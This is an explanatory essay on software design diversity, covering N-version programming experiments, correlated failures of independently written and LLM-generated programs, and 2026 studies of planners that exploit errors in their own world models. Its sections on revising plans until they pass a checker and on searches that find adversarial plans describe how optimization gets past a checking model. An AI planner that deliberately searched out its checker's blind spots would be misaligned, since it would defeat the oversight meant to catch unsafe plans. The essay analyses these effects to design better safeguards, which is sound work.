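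Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that teams could have built, and a particular pair can be much better or worse. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate the model with four possible programs and five possible inputs. Two of the programs fail on exactly the same inputs, so running both adds nothing. Another fails only on one input that all the others handle, so it never fails together with any of them. The formula gives the same expected result for both kinds of pair because it applies before anyone knows which programs will be built.

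Difficulty can also vary because of how a program combines its intermediate results. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls this error masking. Suppose a checking model rejects a route if it finds a blocked aisle, an overloaded robot or a closed door. If it finds that the robot is overloaded, missing a closed door doesn't change the result.

Suppose two models each miss 2% of closed doors, independently, and both would reject 90% of the routes with closed doors for other reasons anyway. Each model wrongly approves 0.2% of those routes, because missing the door changes its verdict only on the other 10%. Both wrongly approve 0.004%, which is ten times the 0.0004% we would expect if their wrong approvals were independent. An engineer who compared only the final verdicts would find strong dependence, even though the models miss doors independently.

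### Different methods and separate hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee's result is pessimistic partly because both versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow the teams to use different methods, so that a situation can have one difficulty for method A and another for method B. The formula becomes:

*chance that both fail = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two difficulties*

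The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both methods, zero if difficulty for one is unrelated to difficulty for the other, and negative if situations that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, each model missed half the hazards in its hardest 1% of situations and 0.1% of the hazards elsewhere. The table keeps those rates but varies how many hard situations the two models share.

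| Share of hard situations in common | Hazards both models miss, per million | Share of the first model's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,501 | 42% |
| Half | 1,256 | 21% |
| One in ten | 260 | 4.3% |
| One in a hundred (zero covariance) | 36 | 0.6% |
| None | 11 | 0.2% |

Each model misses 0.6% of hazards in every row, so testing the models separately couldn't distinguish between the rows. Two models that share only a tenth of their hard situations still miss seven times as many of the same hazards as independent models would. In the warehouse, a camera model and an ultrasonic model might belong near the bottom of the table, and two camera models trained on the same recordings near the top.

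A less accurate checking model can therefore be the better choice. A crude checker that missed 5% of hazards in every situation, hard or easy, would miss about eight times as many overall as the model that misses 0.6%. But because its misses don't depend on difficulty, it would also miss only 5% of the hazards that the planning model missed. The more accurate checker, which has the same hard cases as the planning model, misses 42% of them. This supports the simple radar-based emergency brake that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, provided that its weaknesses differ from those of the main driving system.

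However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out that a very different method can be so unreliable that building a second version with the better method would be preferable. The theory gives less clear advice about voting. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods in a system where two of three versions must agree, unless designers make assumptions that they can't verify in practice.

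Negative covariance has appeared in at least one experiment on checking. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000), Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied the same mathematics to people looking for faults planted in two railway-signalling programs, eight in each. They used data from 27 students who had inspected the code and 36 who had tested how it behaved.

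In one program, the average inspector missed 44% of the faults and the average tester 49%. The researchers calculated that two inspectors would together miss 25.3%, two testers 32.9%, and one of each 17.9%, which is less than the 21.7% expected if their misses were independent. For example, 94% of the testers missed one of the faults, but only 15% of the inspectors did. In the other program, the covariance was slightly positive, and a mixed pair would miss 19.9%, compared with 19.4% under independence. The mixed pair would still miss fewer faults than two inspectors or two testers.

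The size of the benefit is uncertain with only eight faults per program, but the result supports choosing a checker that uses a different method, even if nobody can show that its errors are independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for separately written programs in a real application. Knight and Leveson had firmly rejected independence in their 1986 experiment with 27 such programs.

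### Revising a plan until it passes

So far the checking model has judged each plan once. In practice, a planner whose plan fails the check will usually propose another. Suppose that the checking model wrongly accepts 5% of bad plans, that the planner offers only bad ones, and that the model's errors on successive plans are independent. The chance that at least one bad plan passes is 5% after one attempt, 14% after three and 64% after 20:

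*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64*

If the planner tries another plan after each rejection, the process will select for the checking model's errors, just as the original search selected for the planning model's. This happens even if the planner isn't trying to deceive the checker.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. If 20 versions of a plan share a flaw that the checking model always detects, all 20 will be rejected. But a planner that learns from rejections could find an error in the checking model much sooner than one that makes random changes. The 64% figure falls between these cases, and the true figure depends on how varied the planner's revisions are.

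Even if some of a planner's proposals are good, giving it unlimited attempts won't stop bad plans from being accepted. Suppose 10% of its proposals are good, and the checking model wrongly accepts 5% of bad plans and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it will accept, on average, 98 good plans and 45 bad ones. If the planner keeps proposing until one passes, the accepted plan will be bad about 31% of the time, however many attempts it gets. If 90% of its proposals were good, the accepted plan would be bad about 0.6% of the time.

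*Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), later retitled *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, makes this argument about language models that generate answers until one passes a test. More attempts can't lower the test's chance of accepting a wrong answer, so they can't raise accuracy above a certain limit.

Adding the checking model's score to the planner's own score creates a similar problem. Suppose the planner from the first example ranks its ten routes by the average of the two models' estimates, and the models' errors are unrelated. Averaging reduces the typical error from 10 points to about 7, which helps the planner choose if the routes really differ. But the planner now favors routes that either model overrates, so each model overrates the winner by about 11 points. If the checking model had not been used in the search, its estimate of the winner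 would have been unbiased.

Designers who want both benefits could use one model to check plans during the search and another to check only the final plan. They could also limit how many times the planner can resubmit a plan. The second model would have to stay out of the revision process, because if the planner revised plans after that model rejected them, it would also begin selecting plans that the second model wrongly accepts.

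### The price of a veto

A checking model also rejects safe plans. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, and the model rejects 90% of dangerous plans and 2% of safe ones. In 100,000 plans, it will correctly reject 90 and wrongly reject 1,998. Only about 4% of its rejections are right, so an operator who overrode every rejection would be correct about 96% of the time.

This percentage depends on the planner as much as on the checker. If one plan in 100 were dangerous, the same checker would be right in 31% of its rejections. As the planner improves, a smaller share of rejections are therefore correct, even though the checker still catches the same proportion of dangerous plans.

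The veto can be worth having even if only a small percentage of its rejections are correct, because a false alarm may do much less harm than an accident. With the warehouse planner's scores, a needless detour loses 30 points and a detour that avoids hitting the glass saves 970. Over 100,000 plans, the 90 correct rejections would save 87,300 points and the 1,998 false alarms would lose about 59,900, for a net gain of about 27,400 points.

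However, the 90% must be the detection rate for the dangerous plans that the planner submits. In most of these, the planning model missed the danger. If the two models find exactly the same situations hard, as in the first row of the table, the checking model will catch only 58 of the 100. The veto would then save about 56,300 points, which is less than its false alarms would lose. An engineer who had tested the checking model on ordinary hazards would have found a detection rate above 99% and expected a large benefit.

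### Quantities that only tests can supply

These formulas don't give values for the correlation r, the covariance or the detection rate on the planner's own misses. The difficulty of individual situations is especially hard to measure, because engineers would have to build many models by the same method and count how many failed in each situation. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini consider this unlikely to be feasible. For a particular pair of models, counting the joint failures directly is more practical, and researchers have begun to do this for separately built AI models.

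Random testing takes many tests to confirm a low joint failure rate. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini calculate that engineers need about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and about 46,000 for once in 10,000. Confirming a joint failure rate of 36 per million would take well over 100,000.

It takes less work to collect hazards that the planning model has already missed and run the checking model on those. Out of 50 such hazards, a checking model that has difficulty in the same situations would be expected to miss 21, while an independent one would probably miss none. At a miss rate of 0.6%, finding 50 misses would take about 8,300 hazards, which engineers would have to identify from real events or inspections, not from either model.

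The misses should also come from plans that the planner chose, because its search can make hard situations more common in those plans. If hard situations made up 10% of the chosen plans instead of 1%, each model in the earlier example would miss about 5% of hazards instead of 0.6%. The checking model would then miss 49% of the hazards that the planning model missed.

Engineers would need to repeat the measurement after improving the models. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each version of a program more reliable but the versions less diverse. If engineers correct both world models using the same list of known failures, both models' remaining errors will tend to be in situations the list left out.

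## Experiments with independently written software

Since the 1980s, engineers have counted how often separately written programs fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large experiment to test whether such programs fail independently. Many advocates of N-version programming had assumed that they do, and some aircraft and railway systems already used the technique.

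### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The task was a simplified anti-missile system from an aerospace company. A program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and then decides whether to launch an interceptor. Along the way it produces 241 yes-or-no results, and Knight and Leveson counted a test as a failure if a program crashed or got any of the 241 wrong.

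Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote the program in Pascal from the same specification, under instructions not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification beforehand because an earlier team had run into ambiguities in it. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have filtered out faults that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

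Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Three or more failed on 704 of those, and eight failed on two.

Some joint failures would happen by chance. If the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would determine how many to expect:

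*expected joint failures = 1,000,000 × (1 − chance that no program fails − chance that exactly one fails)*

This comes to about 127, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a Shape of Code blog post that reworks the data. The standard deviation of a count like this is about 11, so the observed 1,255 was roughly 100 standard deviations higher. Knight and Leveson needed a difference of only 2.33 standard deviations to reject independence with 99% confidence.

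Programs written in different states still failed on the same tests. Program 20, from California, failed on all 323 tests that program 8, from Virginia, failed. Program 20 failed on only 936 tests in total, so if their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

### Same slips and different slips

The tests exposed 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. A programmer can test whether points lie on a line by choosing one and measuring the angle between the directions to the other two. If the points are at positions 0, 1 and 3, the angle is zero when measured from 0, because the other two lie in the same direction, and 180 degrees when measured from 1, because they lie in opposite directions.

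More than one programmer forgot the second case, so their programs missed some straight lines. The fault made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because they used the result in different ways. The first program also failed every time the second did, so it would have been useless for checking the second program for this fault.

Programs that contain the same mistake don't always fail on the same tests. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

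In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures back to the code. They found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, while others had made apparently different errors that still caused correlated failures. Certain unusual inputs are hard to handle in several parts of the solution at once, so programs can fail on them for different reasons.

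Bishop gives an example from a later NASA experiment, in which programs calculated an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors and had to ignore any broken ones. A fault that made one program reject too many sensors and a fault that made another reject too few would both tend to show up when a sensor's status changed. The programs would therefore fail at the same moments, even though their code would look diverse to someone inspecting it.

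### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis, who had helped introduce N-version programming, and several of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles attacked the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that the experiment was not real N-version programming because the participants were students on a course who followed no prescribed development method. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also mentioned a participant with more than ten years of professional experience whose faults coincided with those of a student who had none. They accepted that their procedures were not rigorous enough for life-critical software, but said nobody had shown that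 better procedures would make failures independent.

Avizienis and his colleagues also pointed to their own experiment with six flight-control programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. But counting identical faults misses joint failures caused by different faults. The UCLA team had not tested its programs' failures for independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ.

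Critics also objected to the definition of failure. If two of three programs give different wrong answers, a vote has no majority, and the critics argued that the system hasn't produced a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't deliver an answer has failed too. Which view is right depends on the application. A warehouse robot can stop when its models disagree, but an aircraft needs a command. The distinction made no difference in this experiment, because voting separately on each of the 241 results led to the same findings.

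Bishop raises a more serious doubt about how widely the result applies. The launch program combines many conditions with "or", which makes it especially prone to error masking. Bishop calculates that masking alone could make joint failures ten to a hundred times as frequent as independence predicts. Joint failures in the experiment were about ten times as frequent as predicted, so masking may explain much of the excess, and other kinds of programs could show weaker dependence.

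The NASA experiment tests this, because its sensor calculations allow little masking. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs, and a research group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. According to Bishop, a vote among three of these programs failed, on average, a quarter as often as a single program. The main cause was misunderstanding of the specification and of the problem itself. By then the case against assuming independence was strong, but the amount of dependence clearly varied between tasks.

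### Three ordinary programs or one good one

Voting can still help when failures are dependent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated the effect of picking three of Knight and Leveson's programs at random and taking a majority vote. Single programs failed on an average of 698 tests per million and groups of three on an average of 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about one test per million.

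Part of the benefit of using three programs is protection against picking a bad one. Without the worst of the 27, the average single program would fail on 354 tests per million and the average group of three on 32. The improvement would drop from 19-fold to 11-fold, mostly because the average failure rate of single programs would be lower.

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, used this kind of evidence to argue for diversity on grounds of cost. A company with money for three ordinary programs could instead spend it on one excellent program. If voting makes three ordinary programs 19 times as reliable as one, the excellent program must be more than 19 times as reliable as an ordinary one to be the better choice. Hatton judged that the best development methods of the time did not achieve that, and expected the advantage of diversity to grow as reliability targets rose.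 Popov and Strigini note in *Reliability of Diverse Systems* that the argument rests partly on Knight and Leveson's data.

Littlewood and his co-authors checked whether the advantage of voting grows as programs improve. They imitated a better development process by removing the ten worst programs from the 1986 set. Voting then improved reliability 59-fold, which fits Hatton's expectation. But the NASA data showed the opposite. Voting improved reliability 64-fold in one operating condition where single programs failed on 6,387 inputs per million, but only about twofold in the condition where they were most reliable, failing on 38 per million.

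Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that nobody can tell in advance whether the dependence will increase or decrease as programs improve. Hatton's comparison may therefore be right for only some projects.

Bishop's more pessimistic calculation assumes that all faulty programs share the same fault. If each program has a 50% chance of being free of faults, a vote among three is as risky as a single program. At 90% the vote has about a third of the risk, and at 99% about a thirtieth. On these assumptions, diversity is most useful when the programs are already good, so it can't replace careful development.

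### The same task 17 years later

In 2002, 34 teams of students at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote programs for the sensor task that NASA had used in 1985. Cai, Lyu and Vouk compare the two projects in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. The Hong Kong teams had a corrected specification, and their programs had to pass about 1,200 acceptance tests.

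During development, some teams repeated mistakes that the American students had made 17 years earlier in another programming language. For example, 11 NASA programs and four Hong Kong programs failed to cut sensor readings to 12 bits. The repeated mistakes are good evidence that parts of the task itself are difficult, because the two groups had different teachers and colleagues.

The acceptance tests removed most of the shared faults. In 100,000 further tests, 30 of the 34 programs never failed, and one failed twice. The remaining three allow a comparison between the actual number of joint failures for each pair and the number expected from their individual failure counts if the programs failed independently.

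| Pair of programs | Failures of each | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 618 and 1,351 | 8 | 25 |
| 29 and 34 | 2,760 and 1,351 | 37 | 32 |
| 22 and 29 | 618 and 2,760 | 17 | 0 |

The total of 57 joint failures is close to the 62 expected if the programs failed independently, although some pairs had more than expected and others fewer. Three pairs are too few to support a general claim, and program 34 was a poor one whose programmers had hard-coded results for some test cases. Still, Cai and colleagues have a reasonable case that a mature specification and thorough common testing can leave few joint failures. Knight and Leveson deliberately avoided a common acceptance test, so their experiment provides little evidence of how many shared faults such a test would have caught.

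### Diverse software in service

In the 1980s, Airbus used two different programs to control the wing slats and flaps of its A310. They run on separate microprocessors, and if their outputs differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnects and the crew lands using backup procedures. Bishop describes how later Airbus flight controls extend this idea by having one computer issue commands while a second, running different software, monitors it. If their results differ too much, the pair shuts down and another pair with a different mix of software takes over.

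The Space Shuttle used a simpler second program as a backup. Four of its five flight computers ran the same IBM software, and the fifth ran the backup, written by Rockwell, which could fly an ascent or a return to Earth. Over 135 missions, no crew had to switch to the backup in flight. However, NASA called off the first launch attempt, on 10 April 1981, because a timing fault kept the backup from synchronising with the main computers.

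Ariane 5's navigation system had redundancy without diversity. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket carried two identical navigation units running software reused from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a number related to that speed became too large for the 16-bit format the software used to store it. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit shut down a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

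A separately written navigation program might have handled the oversized number and saved the rocket. However, the specification for the units didn't include Ariane 5's flight path, so a second team could have made the same assumption about the speed. The accident is clear evidence against relying on identical copies, but only weak evidence that separate teams would have avoided the fault.

The good record of diverse systems can't show that their programs fail independently. Suppose two flight programs each fail once in a million hours. If they fail independently, both should fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. After 100 million hours without a joint failure, engineers could be 99% confident only that the joint failure rate is below one in 22 million hours. That limit is 46,000 times the rate that independence predicts.

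This kind of evidence cannot realistically show that a system meets the safety target. Knight and Leveson note that US aviation regulators in practice accept no more than one failure per billion hours for a critical system. Showing this with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 150 years for a fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year.

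A clean record may also mean that the individual programs hardly ever failed, or that the dangerous inputs never came up. Nobody knows how the Shuttle's backup would have performed in the emergencies it was built for. A system that compares two outputs records only disagreements, so it does not log cases where both programs give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson cite a survey that found common faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in use in Europe.

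### Programs by language models

Cost used to be the main practical objection to N-version programming, since three programs needed three teams. Language models can now write dozens of versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, language models that can write, run and correct programs. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed a 200-case acceptance test like the original.

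In a million random tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, nearly four times the 115 or so expected if they had failed independently. The ratio in 1986 was ten, but the two ratios aren't directly comparable because the programs' individual failure rates differ. Using different programming languages gave little protection against shared failures, since many programs in Python, Rust and Pascal failed on exactly the same tests.

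Most of the joint failures came from one geometric mistake. Under the specification, a program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, although a circle of radius 5 centred halfway between the first two points already contains all three. If the permitted radius is 6, the agents' method therefore wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

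Voting reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest failed an average of about 416 tests, and none failed more than 419. This suggests that in almost every failing group, two programs made the same mistake about circles and outvoted the third.

Ron and colleagues regard the result as strong evidence for using N-version programming with coding agents. It also supports the rival strategy of looking for one good version, because none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed in the million tests. An engineer who had known this could have used one of them without a vote, but finding it out would have required a better test than the 200-case acceptance test, which let all 21 faulty programs through.

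A single specification is a narrow basis for conclusions. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and compared which of the remaining tests each program failed. On the average problem, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On tests of extreme inputs, the share was 72%.

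A single program had an 88% chance of solving its whole problem, and a vote among five had a 91% chance. This gain was 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. With five programs from the same model, the gain was only 24% of what independent failures would have allowed. Using different programming languages helped a little, and using different prompts hardly helped at all.

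Again, choosing the best model did better than mixing models. The strongest pair of models reached 97% in three-program votes, and the better model of that pair reached 98% alone. The researchers left out the largest frontier models, and stronger models have appeared since, so these percentages will become outdated. They also chose problems of intermediate difficulty, where joint failures are easier to observe.

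Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same underlying error. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on the grid's layout. Different patterns of failure can therefore make a group of programs look more diverse than it is.

### From programs to world models

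Two world models written from the same specification can both inherit its faults, just as two programs can. Bishop describes an early reactor-safety experiment in which 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, only 18 faults remained, and 10 of those came from the specification. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of those from the specification. Testing two warehouse models could likewise miss a harm that their specification doesn't list, such as the blocked fire exit.

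The planner and the world model probably also share hard cases, such as the closed glass door, just as the independently written programs shared the case of three points on a line. The experiments with language models suggest that using a different underlying model helps more than using a different programming language or prompt, though none of these changes makes errors close to independent.

Two programs might avoid failing together if their errors go in opposite directions. When Bishop and his colleagues studied faults in a set of reactor programs, they found pairs that never failed together because one program's errors always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0. A designer could try to get a similar effect by pairing a planning model that sometimes misses obstacles with a checking model that tends to report obstacles that aren't there. This would cause more false alarms.

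Every program in the experiments received the same inputs, but a checking world model can have its own sensors. Bishop recommends diversity at this higher level where possible, because it can also protect against wrong requirements. Some Canadian reactors, for example, have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms. Researchers have also studied diversity in planning, and *Tolerance of Design Faults* (2011) includes work on robots that tolerate deficiencies in their planners' knowledge.

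Comparing two models before deployment may be as useful as comparing them in operation. In a rerun of the reactor experiment, running three programs against each other exposed 31 of 33 distinct faults. Engineers could run two world models on thousands of proposed routes and investigate every disagreement, which would take computer time and some inspection. They would still miss a glass door that both models ignored. Knight and Leveson could detect when programs agreed on a wrong answer because they had a trusted program to compare them with, but engineers would have to check warehouse models against the building itself.

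The biggest difference between these experiments and planning is how the test cases arise. The programs were tested on random inputs, or on inputs that test designers chose without looking for one program's mistakes, whereas a planner's search selects for its own model's errors. In the 1986 experiment, program 20 failed about one random test in 1,000, but it failed every test that program 8 failed. If a search kept finding inputs that program 8 got wrong, program 20, used as its checker, would fail on almost all of them too. None of these experiments included such a search, so their joint failure rates may greatly underestimate the rate for a planner and its checking model.

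## Experiments with planners that search their own world model

In 2026 several research groups let a planner search its own world model and then executed the plans it chose, which the software experiments had not done. Most of the groups used latent world models, neural networks that compress a camera image into a list of numbers and predict how those numbers change after an action. The planner receives a picture of the goal and scores each plan by how close its predicted final numbers are to the numbers for that picture. The researchers ran the planning experiments in simulators, so they could execute many plans from the same starting point and see where each one led.

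### The cross-entropy method

Most of these planners search with the cross-entropy method, which samples many plans and then samples again near the best ones. A typical search works like this:

1. The planner draws 300 random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, which has a centre and a spread for each action.
2. The world model predicts where each sequence will lead, and the planner calculates the predicted costs.
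3. The planner keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted costs.
4. It moves the centre to the average of those 30 and adjusts the spread to match theirs.
5. After 30 rounds, it returns the centre as its plan.

A search tends to pick overrated plans, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Here, the plans kept from each round also determine where the next round samples, so if the model overrates a whole region of plans, the search can move into that region and stay there.

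### Longer searches and worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) executed the planner's current plan after every round of search, rather than only after the last. In their Wall task, a simulated agent must pass through a door to reach a goal in the next room. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 60 rounds, the success rate was 0.28.

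The planner had found a working plan for 122 of the problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. Wherever Tian and colleagues could compare the two plans, the failing one had the lower predicted cost. They also found that, on average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was present in their true costs at round 10, but only 44% at round 20. By round 20, then, the planner was selecting mostly on model error.

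They repeated the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a similar search that weights all the samples by how well they score instead of keeping only the best. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

| World model | Task | Search | Solved in some round | Lost by the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
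| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 52% |
| LeWM | Reacher (two-jointed arm) | Cross-entropy | 137 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 32% |
| LeWM | Cube (robot arm moving a cube) | MPPI | 151 | 17% |
| LeWM | Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 14% |

The other six lost at most 8%, and DINO-WM lost none on two other tasks. The harm therefore comes from errors in the model that a long search can reach, not from the length of the search itself.

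Forbidding unusual actions solved only part of the problem. When Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range in the training data, the loss on Wall fell from 52% to 37%, but on Cube it stayed at 16%. In the failing Cube plans, each action was ordinary, but the model mispredicted the combination.

Replanning from new observations was more effective. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a planner steering a ball through a maze succeeded in 77% of trials with a single plan and in 91% when it replanned every few steps. The planner still checks its plans against its own model, but with fresh data. This works if the robot can recover from its first mistake, which may not be possible if it has already hit a glass door.

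### Scoring predictions and scoring outcomes

A safeguard that looked for signs of trouble in the model's own predictions would take fewer resources. Tian and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how often different scores ranked a failing plan as worse than a successful one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The predicted cost did so 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube. The best of several measures of how unusual the predicted states looked reached 56% and 63%. The model predicted a realistic ending for nearly all the failing plans.

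*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the same cost formula worked well on real outcomes. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the formula ranked a failing plan as worse than a successful one 94% of the time using the image the plan actually produced, but 54% of the time using the model's prediction of that image. Among plans for the same task, it put 98% of pairs in the right order on real outcomes and 25% on predictions, which is worse than guessing.

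Each task also had a known solution, taken from a demonstration. Its real cost was zero, but the model predicted a cost of about 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the failing plans the search chose. Replaying a failing plan in the planning model would therefore confirm the wrong choice.

More accurate predictions don't always help a planner choose a better plan. Zhang and Li measured how much a planner lost by picking the top-ranked of its final candidates, as a share of what a random pick would lose. In the ball maze, the share fell from 61% to 6% when they scored real outcomes instead of predictions. In PushT, a task where a pusher moves a T-shaped block into position, it fell only from 58% to 53%. The distance to the goal picture is a poor measure of success in that task. In the terms used for the warehouse robot, this is a fault in the specification, and a checking model that used the same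 distance would share it.

### Failures from too little search

Planning sometimes fails because the search never tries a good plan. Jia and colleagues tested for this by calculating the predicted cost of the known solution. In 29 of 34 PushT failures with one model and 23 of 28 with another, the solution had a lower predicted cost than every plan the search had tried, so the model would have ranked it first if the search had found it. On Metaworld, by contrast, in all 67 failures with the first model, the search had tried a plan whose predicted cost was no higher than the solution's.

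They classed 19 of 25 failures on Wall as search failures too. Both this finding and the result of Tian and colleagues can be right, although they seem to contradict each other, because a failing plan can be overrated and still have a higher predicted cost than a solution that the search never tried.

The remedy depends on this distinction. With the first model, searching with four times as many samples raised success on PushT from 62 to 70 of 96 problems, but success on Metaworld went from 45 to 43 of 112. With the second model, success on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, a change that could be due to chance.

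In another Metaworld test, the researchers gave the planner 30 demonstrated action sequences for each of 168 new tasks. Using the model to choose among the sequences solved at most 87 tasks, while averaging them without the model solved 127. But averaging needed the hand's goal position to select suitable demonstrations, and solved only 13 tasks without it.

The quality of a world model can affect how its planner fails. Jia and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of a PushT model to 6 bits while keeping the tasks and the search the same. The share of failures in which the model overrated a bad plan rose from 22% to 80%.

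### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues proposed a fix called the round-trip check, which takes little compute. The world model predicts states from actions, and a small extra network estimates the actions from each pair of successive states. During the search, the planner penalizes any plan whose actions differ from those the network estimates from the predicted states.

The world models in this study predict one state for every five actions. Two consecutive states don't determine the five actions between them, because one large step followed by four pauses can end in the same place as five small steps. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. On Wall, a version that tried to recover each action raised success to 0.64, while the version that used sums raised it to 0.76.

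Training the network took 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, using the same recordings as the world model. The network added at most 3.1% to planning time. Success on Cube rose from 0.64 to 0.79. With JEPA-WM and MPPI, success on Wall rose from 0.56 to 0.94. On Wall with DINO-WM, stopping the search at its best round would have given a success rate of 0.56.

The Wall result is surprising because DINO-WM's training data contained a mistake. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving one. The model learned both rates and predicted only half the true change in position for each action, and the search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues corrected the labels and retrained the model, it reached 0.82 without the check.

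The round-trip check came close to that without corrected labels, because it never compares a plan with the agent's true position. It tests whether actions and predicted states fit together as they did in the recordings, so ordinary actions can pass even when a label is consistently wrong. The oversized actions failed because the sums that the network read back didn't match those in the plan. The penalty thus moved the search towards plans that the model ranked more reliably, and 80% of a cost difference still carried over to true costs at round 20.

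The extra network uses a different method from the planning model but shares its training data and the software that interprets images. It would not help with the warehouse's glass door. The planning model predicts a robot rolling forward through the doorway, the network infers "forward" from that prediction, and the two agree. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives another reason for caution, noting in a discussion of data labelling that errors in such backward models accumulate at the edges of the training data. A planner's search can easily reach those edges.

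The check also had practical limits. On Reacher, where the effects of successive motor forces don't simply add up, success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. For planners that rarely lost good plans, the check brought little or no benefit and sometimes seemed to do harm. With JEPA-WM on PushT, for example, success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. When the search on Wall ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65, as one would expect if the search had started to find plans that also got past the penalty.

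### Retraining on failures

Another remedy is to correct the model using the planner's mistakes. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) built a planner that learns to improve plans by practising inside a world model. When they examined its failures on Cube, they found that one model predicted the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. The planner had learned to rely on grasps that worked only in the model.

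They executed the planner's plans in the simulator, added thousands of the resulting recordings to the original data, and retrained first the world model and then the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with this model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with a second one. These figures overstate the planner's ability, because a robot that does nothing succeeds in 56% of the problems. Measured as a share of the remaining 44%, success rose from 83% to 89% and from 67% to 85%.

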